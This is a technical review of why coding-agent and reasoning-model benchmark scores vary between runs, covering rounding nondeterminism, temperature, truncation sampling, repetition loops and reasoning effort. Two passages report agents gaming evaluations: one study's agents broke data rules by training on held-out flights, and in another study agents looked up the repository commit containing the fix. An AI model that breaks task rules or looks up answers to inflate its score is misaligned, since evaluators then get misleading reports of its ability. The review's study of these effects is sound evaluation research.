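On a competition set with 30 problems, the same model's score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points under BF16, close to the 9.1 points expected from 30 independent coin flips. The two models that do not write long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on that set, which is consistent with long outputs giving small errors more chances to affect the result. The researchers deliberately changed the hardware, so these figures do not estimate the spread between two runs on one machine.

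Once an agent starts to act, its environment adds further differences between runs. A test program may print how long it took, and a slow command may hit a time limit in one run and finish in another. These differences enter the conversation and change every later token score. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists rate limits, retries, unstable responses from outside services and lenient scoring rules as additional causes, but does not measure them separately.

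### What batch-invariant inference fixes and costs

Engineers can remove the effect of server load by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines describe how to do this for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that involve long sums. LMSYS built on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used server program.

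The batch-invariant kernel is slower because it can no longer split the work in whichever way is fastest. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the article, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes a test in which the batch-invariant version produced the same completion every time but took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Yuan and colleagues try to reduce the rounding error itself. Calculating everything in FP32 makes differences rare, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged between set-ups.

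Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can change with a different GPU or software version, and the kernels have no effect on an agent's tools. Only whoever runs the model can install these kernels, so customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to offer them.

A repeatable score is not necessarily more representative. Suppose rounding determines whether an agent solves a task or fails it. Fixing the order of additions will produce the same outcome in every run, but a different, equally valid order might have produced the other outcome. Fixing the order therefore hides the variation and reports one arbitrary outcome.

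### How one token leads to a different outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of rollouts on the same task and located the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding delayed the split by a few dozen tokens, and the split typically came within the first 1% of the text. The model has probably not run a command that early, so rounding can explain most of these first differences but the environment cannot.

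In one example, Qwen3-32B attempts the same task in two nano-agent rollouts at temperature 0. The task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class divides a long list into pages, and the task is to add a method for looping over the pages directly. Both rollouts begin with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, in which the model restates the request and plans to find the class.

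The two rollouts diverge at token 94, where the first continues with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". These sentences mean nearly the same thing, but different commands follow. The first rollout searches only `django/core/paginator.py`, on the assumption that this is the right file, while the second searches the whole `django/core/` directory, so their contexts now differ. The first rollout edits the correct file but inserts the new method in the wrong place, which breaks the Python syntax and causes the tests to fail. The second examines the surrounding code more carefully, inserts the method in the right place and solves the task.

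The example shows that two greedy rollouts can end in opposite outcomes, but not that the wording at token 94 caused the failure. The agent made the fatal mistake later, when it placed the method, and there were many other near-ties before that. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from each of the two openings and compare the success rates. If the rates were equal, the early split would be only the first of many points where the rollouts could diverge.

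### Whether temperature 0 reduces the spread

Bjarnason and colleagues remark that the variance never decreases at temperature 0 and sometimes increases, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish an increase. The measured standard deviation is higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs and equal in the other two. If two sets of ten runs have the same true variance, their measured variances will differ by a factor of more than about 4.0 in only 5% of cases. The largest variance ratio in the table is 2.9, for a rise in standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

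Pooling the six pairs gives a more precise comparison. The average variance at temperature 0 was about 1.5 times that at the recommended temperatures, which is below the ratio of about 1.8 needed for statistical significance. The 95% interval for the true ratio is about 0.8 to 2.6. For evaluators who choose temperature 0 to get steadier scores, this means that it is unlikely to have reduced the variance by more than about a fifth, and may have left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

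Setting the temperature to 0 removes thousands of random draws but makes little difference to run noise, because run noise depends on each task's success probability p_i, not on how many random events went into a rollout. A greedy rollout follows a fixed path until two tokens are nearly tied, and then rounding determines which one is chosen. A few such branches are enough to make the outcome uncertain. A rollout at temperature 1 has far more branches, but it still ends in either success or failure, with a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). Changing the temperature can also change the p_i, as it evidently did for DeepSWE-preview, whose average score was much lower at temperature 0.

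In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, with three reasoning strategies on three tasks: an arithmetic puzzle, university science problems and writing sonnets. They ran each of the nine combinations 30 times at each of three temperatures, 0, 0.35 and 0.7. In two combinations every run had the same score, so they can't be used to compare spread. In the other seven, the range covered by the middle half of the scores was about as wide at temperature 0 as at 0.7, or wider.

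Potatmitis and colleagues found that setting a closed model's temperature to 0 did not make its scores repeatable. They conclude that token sampling cannot be the dominant source of the variation, but their data do not establish this. Sampling could well produce most of the spread at temperature 0.7, while something else produces an equal amount at temperature 0. Their strategies also contain sources of randomness that remain at temperature 0. Fleet of Agents, for example, keeps several lines of reasoning going and selects among them by a process modelled on evolution.

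### Fifty-two runs on one task

A benchmark score averages over hundreds of tasks, which hides most of the variation in any one of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) studies a single task in depth. An agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and the agent may run 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then score the final program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one. The starting program scores 0.7148.

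Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Scores within a pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

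Some differences were too large for this noise to explain. Switching to a larger model from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091, which is 7.1 standard errors from zero. But the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs of the two models, close to what a normal distribution predicts for a difference of that size.

Very little of the variation came from scoring; most came from what the agents did, which sometimes meant taking a different approach altogether. Retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, and the researchers estimate the sampling error from the million test flights at about 0.0005. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on flights reserved for evaluation. Those runs included the seven highest scores, and counting them raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133.

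The study cannot establish the standard deviation of a whole benchmark's score. If scores on 500 tasks each varied this much and independently, the standard deviation of their average would be about 22 times smaller. The researchers also did not compare temperatures, and they left the reasoning level at its default. They accessed the models through commercial services that could change from day to day, so the variation includes the effects of any such changes. When they scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the standard deviation fell to 0.0060, but the gap between the pairings shrank even more, to 0.0021.

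### Hardware limits and shared disturbances

If the machine executing an agent's commands runs out of memory, the operating system may kill a test halfway through. On a slower machine, a command that would have succeeded may exceed its time limit. An evaluator who counts these events as failures is partly measuring the machine. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each question after 120 seconds and marked unfinished ones as wrong, so a slow response from the provider could also lower the score.

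None of these experiments varied only the hardware, so none measures its effect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave their agents 8 GB of memory in one study and 6 GB in the next, but they also changed other conditions. They found that runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.55 within pairings). But an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer, so this does not show that a larger budget would have helped.

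Limits set by the scaffold raise the same difficulty. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per rollout and nano-agent allowed 500. Devstral-2 solved about 35% of tasks with R2E-Gym and 64% with nano-agent. The scaffolds differ in many other ways, so the limit may explain much of that gap or almost none of it.

The formula for σ assumes that tasks are independent, which would not hold if a hardware problem affected many of them in one run. In ReasonBENCH, however, Potatmitis and colleagues found that shifts that moved a whole run up or down accounted for only about 1% of the variance in individual results. About a quarter of the variance remained after accounting for the task, the system, the run and token use, which is consistent with independent variation on single tasks. But most of their tasks need no outside tools, so the result may not carry over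 to coding agents on an overloaded machine.

### What repeated runs show about closed models

There is less evidence on closed models. In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents on GAIA, whose questions often require an assistant to use several tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

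They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to judge whether a test gives consistent results:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the average variance between attempts at the same question. The ICC is 1 when every question has a fixed outcome and 0 when all questions have the same success probability. The variance ceiling that Zhou and colleagues use is 1/ICC. On FRAMES the ICC ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 with web search to 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search, so unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of a single-run score by a factor of 2.0 for GPT-5 and 1.4 for GPT-4o.

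Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, but the ICC can rise even when an agent's results vary more between runs. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. The published variances imply a within-question variance (σ_w²) of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's score on those questions would therefore vary more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points compared with 4.1 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 has the higher ICC because its success probabilities differ much more between questions, whereas GPT-4o fails nearly all of them and so has little variance within or between questions.

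The number of attempts also affects the ICC. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. The researchers estimate the between-question variance, σ_b², from the variance of the questions' average scores. With T attempts per question, those averages still contain run noise with variance σ_w²/T, so a small T makes the questions look more different than they are. Subtracting σ_w²/T from the estimate would remove most of the drop.

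Across the eight models and search settings that the researchers tested on FRAMES, the within-question variance was between 0.06 and 0.10. A benchmark of 500 tasks with the same variance would have a σ of 1.1 to 1.4 points, which is within the range of 0.7 to 1.8 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on coding agents. So there is no sign that closed models are free of run noise, or that they have much more of it than open ones.

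We can infer little about the causes of that agreement, because the agents with web search could receive different pages on each attempt, another language model judged the answers, and the researchers did not vary the temperature. If a provider locks a model's temperature, an outside evaluator can measure the total spread at the provider's settings but cannot turn off sampling to see how much remains. The evaluator also cannot control the server load or the hardware, and the provider may update the system between runs.

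Scores of newer, higher-scoring models can vary less between runs. For an average score s on N tasks with independent outcomes, the standard deviation between runs, σ, cannot exceed √(s(1 − s)/N). On 500 tasks, this limit is 2.1 points for an agent that solves 35% of them, 1.3 points at 90%, and 1.0 point at 95%. The σ values measured on open models with scores between 16% and 64% are therefore too high for some of the strongest closed models. Finding the actual σ for those models requires running them repeatedly.

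## Experiments that change the temperature of a coding agent

Bjarnason and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) did not reduce the variation between runs, but it substantially lowered one model's average score. In the nano-agent scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% with greedy decoding. Devstral-2's score barely changed, from 63.5% at temperature 0.2 to 63.8% with greedy decoding.

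### Greedy decoding against the recommended temperature

The averages that Bjarnason and colleagues measured over ten runs, in percent, are below. The last column adds a 95% interval, calculated from their standard deviations:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 | Change at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (at 0.6) | 16.4 | 0.0 ± 0.9 |
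| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (at 0.6) | 22.3 | −1.6 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (at 1.0) | 20.4 | −11.0 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (at 1.0) | 19.2 | −15.2 ± 1.4 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (at 0.2) | 63.8 | +0.3 ± 1.3 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (at 0.2) | 35.4 | +0.5 ± 1.5 |

Both drops for DeepSWE-preview are more than 20 standard errors from zero. The 1.6-point drop for Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym is barely significant, and even if there were no real effects, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of the six comparisons would reach significance.

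Greedy decoding (temperature 0) also reverses the ranking of two models. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from, by 10.5 points when each runs at its recommended temperature, but loses by 3.1 points when both run at 0. An evaluator who set both to 0 to treat them equally would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse.

The Devstral-2 results are weak evidence about the effect of temperature in general, because 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding. At that temperature, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 150 times as likely to be sampled. Testing whether Devstral-2 is insensitive to temperature would require much higher temperatures.

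### A sweep from 0.1 to 1.0

Mistral and All Hands AI covered a wider range with an earlier and smaller model, Devstral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters. For their technical report *Devstral* (2025), they ran it on SWE-bench Verified in All Hands AI's OpenHands scaffold, with at most 100 turns per attempt:

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 54.6% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
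| 0.4 | 42.4% | 52.2% | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 60.4% |

Pass@1 hardly changes with temperature. All sixteen figures in the table are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, or one task in 500, so each is probably just the percentage of tasks solved within the first k attempts. If so, every pass@1 figure comes from a single run.

The table can also be used to estimate the noise. The gap between pass@2 and pass@1 equals the mean of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. The gap averages 9.65 points here, which implies a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points. If temperature had no effect, the best and worst of four runs would still differ by 2.9 points on average, and these four differ by only 1.2. In a separate experiment, first attempts at temperature 0 solved 43.0% of tasks. Devstral-Small therefore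 shows nothing close to DeepSWE-preview's 11-point drop, but a real difference of 2 or 3 points between two temperatures could easily have gone undetected.

At pass@4, the two lower temperatures score slightly higher. Mistral and All Hands AI call this counter-intuitive, because higher temperatures usually benefit more from extra attempts in competitive programming. The difference may be due to chance. If the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution that matches the average pass@1 and pass@2, pass@4 has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest scores of four equally good temperatures would typically differ by 2.4 points. The observed difference is 2.8 points. The widest gap, 4.2 points at pass@3, would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

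At pass@4, temperature 1.0 scored 1.6 points lower than temperature 0.1, with a 95% interval from about 5 points lower to 2 points higher. The higher temperature is therefore unlikely to have helped by much more than 2 points.

### Best temperature and number of attempts

The expectation that higher temperatures work better when a model gets more attempts goes back to the 2021 work of Chen and colleagues on Codex, a code model. A small version of Codex did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 (one attempt) and 0.8 for pass@100 (100 attempts). Chen and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of samples at higher temperatures, and concluded that evaluators should tune the temperature separately for each number of attempts.

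A year later, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) qualified this finding. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, a temperature of 0.8 already lowered pass@100 on the same short Python functions. The paper suggests that too much diversity can hurt a better model more than it helps.

Coding agents depend less on temperature for variety than models writing short functions do. When a model writes a ten-line function at a low temperature, repeated samples may be nearly identical, so extra attempts add little. Agent rollouts diverge within the first few dozen tokens even under greedy decoding, and the agent then reads different files and gets different test results in each one. Three extra attempts raised Devstral-Small's score by 18.8 points at temperature 0.1 and by 16.8 points at 1.0. However, this result covers only four attempts, and high temperatures could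 still have an advantage with many more, such as 100.

Two other studies suggest that moderate changes in temperature have small effects that vary between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two unnamed models as agents at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with ten attempts per task. One succeeded most often at around 0.85 to 1.0, and the other at 0.55. The second was less sensitive to temperature, but the researchers had restricted its choice of tokens with top-p and top-k, so the different results may not be due to the models themselves.

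The other study, *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), includes a closed model. It tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasons about the code in seven repositories. The model scored 67.0% at temperature 0 and 68.0% at 1.0. Its score was higher at 1.0 on six repositories and the same on one, which hints at a small real advantage. Even if the advantage is real, it is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified.

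### Above temperature 1

In November 2026, Roush and colleagues published a test of coding agents at temperatures well above the usual range. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, in mini-SWE-agent on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and varied both the temperature and the truncation rule. Besides the common rules they included two newer ones. P-less keeps every token that is at least as likely as the chance that two random draws would give the same token. Top-nσ keeps token i if

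z_i ≥ z_max − n·s

where z_max is the highest score and s is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole vocabulary. They set n to 1. The share of issues solved was:

| Truncation rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| P-less | 33% | 49% | 50% |
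| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

At temperature 1, no rule differed significantly from top-p. At temperature 2, top-nσ agents solved 51 issues and top-p agents solved none.

The collapse also occurred with larger models and a different set of issues. Roush and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and tested all three models on another 100 issues. Across the 500 combinations of model and issue in these tests, top-p agents solved 253 at temperature 1 and none at temperature 2. Top-nσ agents solved 259 at temperature 1 and 277 at temperature 2.

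The evidence that a higher temperature helps under a strict truncation rule is mixed. In the table, the top-nσ score rises from 36% to 51%, but on the 100 fresh issues the same model solved 46% at both temperatures. Part of the rise may come from the limit of 250 steps per attempt. Across the three models, agents with strict rules submitted a patch in 92–100% of attempts at the higher temperatures, but in only 71–86% at temperature 1, where some ran out of steps.

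Roush and colleagues also twice ran a longer version of the test, with 50 issues and 500 steps. At temperature 1, every rule tested in both rounds scored between 8 and 20 points lower in the second. The drop is unexplained, but run noise would rarely lower every score by that much, so something else probably differed between the rounds. The gap between top-nσ and top-p at temperature 1.5 was far larger than these drops and appeared in both rounds. Top-nσ solved 52% of the issues and then 56%, while top-p solved 0% and then 2%.

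### Why the truncation rule decides the outcome

The difference lies in the candidate set, the tokens that remain after truncation. Software usually applies the temperature before truncating, and in that order the set grows with the temperature under most rules. Roush and colleagues illustrate this with a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B. After the words "launched over three hundred years ago," top-p keeps 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. Min-p keeps 4 and 8, while top-nσ keeps the same 3 tokens at both temperatures.

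Temperature doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps, because it divides every score by the same number. The distance between a token's score and the highest score therefore shrinks by the same factor as the standard deviation. Top-k keeps 50 tokens at any temperature, which is too many at most steps. When only one token makes sense, temperature 2 gives much more probability to the other 49.

Truncating before applying temperature stops the candidate set from growing under the other rules too. With the vocabulary of three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, and top-p at 0.9, applying temperature 2 first keeps all three tokens and gives the last a probability of 0.19. Truncating first removes the last token, and temperature 2 then gives the other two probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38.

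Roush and colleagues tested this reversal on long stories, which another language model graded from 1 to 10. At temperature 3, min-p and P-less scored just over 1 in the usual order and more than 4 when truncation came before temperature. Top-p recovered only partly, because even at temperature 1 it sometimes keeps many unlikely tokens. On LongProc, a benchmark of long structured output with fixed scoring rules, truncating first raised the score for top-p 0.95 from 1% to 25% at temperature 1.5. They did not test the reversal on coding agents, but the same explanation should apply there.

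A temperature and top-p value that severely harm one model's performance can be harmless on another. Gemma-4-31B agents solved 49–55% of the fresh issues at temperature 1.5 under every rule tested, including top-p. In long generations at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token per step for Gemma, compared with tens of thousands for Qwen3.5-27B. Roush and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from a cap on Gemma's token scores, though they did not test the cap separately.

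These results matter less for ordinary benchmark runs, which rarely go above temperature 1. La Rosa's *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) also found, outside agent tasks, that truncation improves accuracy where temperature has already damaged it and otherwise makes little difference. A mismatch between common truncation rules is therefore unlikely to matter much when comparing agents at temperature 1 or below, as long as the models still work well at that temperature.

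### Rare bad tokens in long rollouts

Long rollouts also give rare mistakes many chances to occur. If 1 token in 10,000 is bad, only about 14% of 20,000-token rollouts will contain no bad tokens. A bad token can be a stray character or a missing quotation mark that makes a command impossible to run.

Roush and colleagues counted such malformed commands for their three Qwen3.5 models. At temperature 1.5, agents made an average of 15 per attempt with top-k, 6.6 with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ. At temperature 2, agents with looser sampling rules usually produced three to five malformed commands within their first few turns, after which the scaffold ended the attempt.

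They also introduced the problem deliberately by modifying top-nσ to always keep at least two tokens, even where only one was plausible. At temperature 2, malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt, and the share of issues solved fell to 22%. At temperature 1.5, the increase was smaller, from 0.04 to 1.4, and the agents still solved 42%. This is good evidence that unlikely tokens cause the failures, because the change affected only the steps where top-nσ would have left a single choice.

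The evidence that bad tokens accumulate harmfully is weaker at ordinary temperatures. Agents that sampled from the full vocabulary at temperature 1 solved 34% of the first 100 issues, about as many as agents with any truncation rule. In the first tests of the two larger models, agents without truncation solved 72% and 66%, while agents with top-p solved 66% and 56%. If an unlikely token often ruined a rollout at temperature 1, agents without truncation should have solved noticeably fewer issues.

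Agents can recover from many mistakes. For example, a mistyped command usually returns an error message, and the model can correct it on the next turn. The harm from a bad token therefore depends partly on the scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent ends an attempt after repeated format errors. A scaffold that allowed more errors might let some of those attempts recover, but probably not the ones in which every command is garbled. A stray token in the model's reasoning may have no effect, or it may lead the agent to work on the wrong file for several turns.

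### Repetition loops at low temperature

Very low temperatures cause a different failure, in which the model loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

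Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. Small models looped more often. At low temperature, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for the version with 32 billion. Most models also looped more on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

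OpenThinker3 was trained to reason by imitating the output of a larger model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its responses, and QwQ-32B looped in 4%. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

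They propose that such errors cause loops in two ways. One occurs when the right next step is hard to learn and an easy alternative makes no progress. Suppose the training examples continue with the right step 70% of the time and restate something already known 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is right, it does best in training by giving each a 14% probability. The restatement, at 30%, is then the most likely option, so greedy decoding picks it. The model arrives at a similar point in its reasoning, and greedy decoding picks the restatement again. At temperature 1, the model would choose one of the five steps 70% of the time and soon move on.

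The other mechanism can cause looping even without a hard step. If several continuations are about equally good, small errors make the model more likely to choose one, and it tends to choose the same one whenever a similar situation recurs. Each repetition then makes another more likely, as happened in GPT-2. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated both mechanisms in small models they trained on an artificial path-finding task. They found similar patterns in the output of real reasoning models, but could not establish how much of the looping each mechanism causes.

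A higher temperature helps a model get out of a loop but does not correct what the model has learned. Even at temperature 1, the OpenThinker3 students wrote longer responses than their teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

Loops can lower accuracy considerably, because a response that repeats itself until it reaches the output limit usually contains no answer. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on a set of mathematics problems and measured 61.7% accuracy with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found gaps of 12 to 18 points between greedy decoding and sampling for a model from the same family after various forms of training. The gaps were below 2 points for Qwen2.5-Math, which writes much shorter answers.

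There is less evidence for agents. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tested QwQ-32B's tool use on 1,000 tasks. Sampling reduced the number of attempts with severe repetition from 34 to 22, but the overall score stayed at about 75.5%. Each response could have at most 1,024 tokens, so the model had much less opportunity to loop than in a long reasoning chain.

Looping could explain why DeepSWE-preview scores so badly at temperature 0, but Bjarnason and colleagues did not measure how often it loops. Their result for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, counts against looping as a general rule, because its score in nano-agent was the same at 0.6 and 0. DeepSWE-preview's poor score at temperature 0 is therefore probably related to its further training.

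Greedy decoding can also fail without repetition. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a coding agent with a separately trained component that searches the repository and returns the relevant files. On 450 tasks, the component's success rate at finding the right files was 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 at temperature 0.9. It returned a result on only 21% of tasks with greedy decoding, compared with 72% at temperature 0.9. The results it did return were somewhat better with greedy decoding (0.52 against 0.43). The component had therefore learned to find files, but its most likely next step was too often something other than returning them.

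### A mismatch with the training temperature

Reinforcement learning may explain the results for both DeepSWE-preview and the file-searching component. During training, the model samples many attempts at a fixed temperature, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. This improves the model's behaviour at that temperature. The algorithm never directly rewards the path that greedy decoding would follow, which the model may rarely take when it samples.

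The comparison between DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B fits this explanation. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it with reinforcement learning and recommend a temperature of 1.0. Its gain over Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym is large at the recommended temperatures and disappears at 0. But the two models differ in everything that the training changed. Bjarnason and colleagues also tested only one temperature above 0 for each model, so their data cannot show whether the score falls steadily as the temperature drops from 1.0 or only close to 0.

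Experiments on mathematics give mixed results. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning often scored higher as the sampling temperature rose, while models trained only to be more certain of their next token scored lower. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning raises useful tokens to the middle of the distribution, where only a higher temperature selects them often enough. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning performed about equally well across temperatures, while the model it started from got worse above 1.0. The trained model therefore seems robust to temperature rather than dependent on one setting.

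The training temperature affects what a model learns. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares training runs that began with the same model but used different temperatures. At 0.6, the model explored too little and ended up with a worse result. At 1.0, it explored so much at first that it earned few rewards, which slowed its learning. A temperature of 0.85 worked better. These results do not show that an agent performs best at the temperature used in training.

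Devstral-Small is a possible counterexample. Its developers also finished its training with reinforcement learning on agent rollouts, yet its pass@1 was flat at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. They had first trained it to imitate successful rollouts, which may have made its most likely sequence of actions a good one. A proper test would train copies of one agent at different temperatures, then measure each copy over the same range of temperatures.

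### Temperature and seeds in mathematics benchmarks

Much of the worry about decoding settings comes from mathematics, where the measured effects are larger than for most agents. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine small reasoning models on three sets of problems. Accuracy changed by up to 15 points when temperature varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, and by up to 8 points when top-p varied at a fixed temperature. Higher temperatures produced the best scores but also more variation between runs, and the paper recommends using the best temperature for each model.

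They also ran each model with 20 seeds and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst seeds than a standard deviation. Two of their problem sets have only 30 and 40 questions, and if outcomes are independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. Gaps this large can still reverse the order of many models, since one more correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 points.

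Some of the apparent effect of temperature is also seed noise. On the two small sets, Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten seeds per setting. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.9. Even if temperature had no effect, the best of eleven temperatures would then beat the worst by about 6 points. Seed noise could therefore explain a swing of 5 or 6 points, but not one of 15.

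These figures may not apply to coding agents, for several reasons. The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and most were trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, which makes them the kind that loops most at low temperature. They wrote one long answer without tools, so they could not run a test, see it fail and try something else. SWE-bench Verified also has more than ten times as many tasks as the two small problem sets, so its scores are much less noisy. Coding agents can still be just as sensitive to temperature, as DeepSWE-preview's drop of 11 to 15 points shows, but Devstral-Small's score stayed flat across the temperatures tested. Evaluators can find out how sensitive an agent is only by running it at more than one temperature.

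## Experiments that change how much a model reasons

Several leading providers no longer let users set a temperature but still let them set a reasoning effort level. In experiments that keep the model and scaffold fixed, raising the effort from its lowest level to its highest usually improves an agent's score, often by 10 points or more. The gain varies widely, and in some experiments the score falls.

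### Eight models on two agent benchmarks

In one of the broadest tests, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent attempted each task once per effort level.

They used two versions of SWE-Bench Pro. In the original, the repository's history can contain the commit that fixed the issue, so an agent can look up the answer. For the corrected version, Sun and colleagues deleted the history and blocked almost all internet access. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the lowest reasoning level and at the highest level tested:

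| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4 → 70.8 | 38.6 → 84.1 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.2 → 74.2 | 56.8 → 72.7 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4 → 82.0 | 61.4 → 77.3 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 54.5 → 79.5 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 65.9 → 70.5 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 31.5 → 37.1 | 18.2 → 65.9 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
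| Kimi K3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 65.9 → 93.2 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 → 69.7 | 59.1 → 84.1 | 54.5 → 72.7 |
| Average change | +8.6 | +25.9 | +8.2 |

The lowest reasoning level is "low" for every model except GLM-5.2, where it is "high". The highest is "xhigh" for the GPT and Claude models and "max" for the others.

Many of the changes for single models could be due to chance. If these agents vary as much per task as a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points on Terminal-Bench and 7 points on the 44 software tasks. The averages over eight models are more reliable, with standard errors of about 1.8 and 2.5 points. Higher effort therefore helped on average, even without access to the answers.

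The average gain was three times as large when agents could find the fix in the repository. GPT-5.6-sol read the commit containing the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. Most of the apparent benefit of effort on the original benchmark therefore probably came from looking up answers rather than from better programming.

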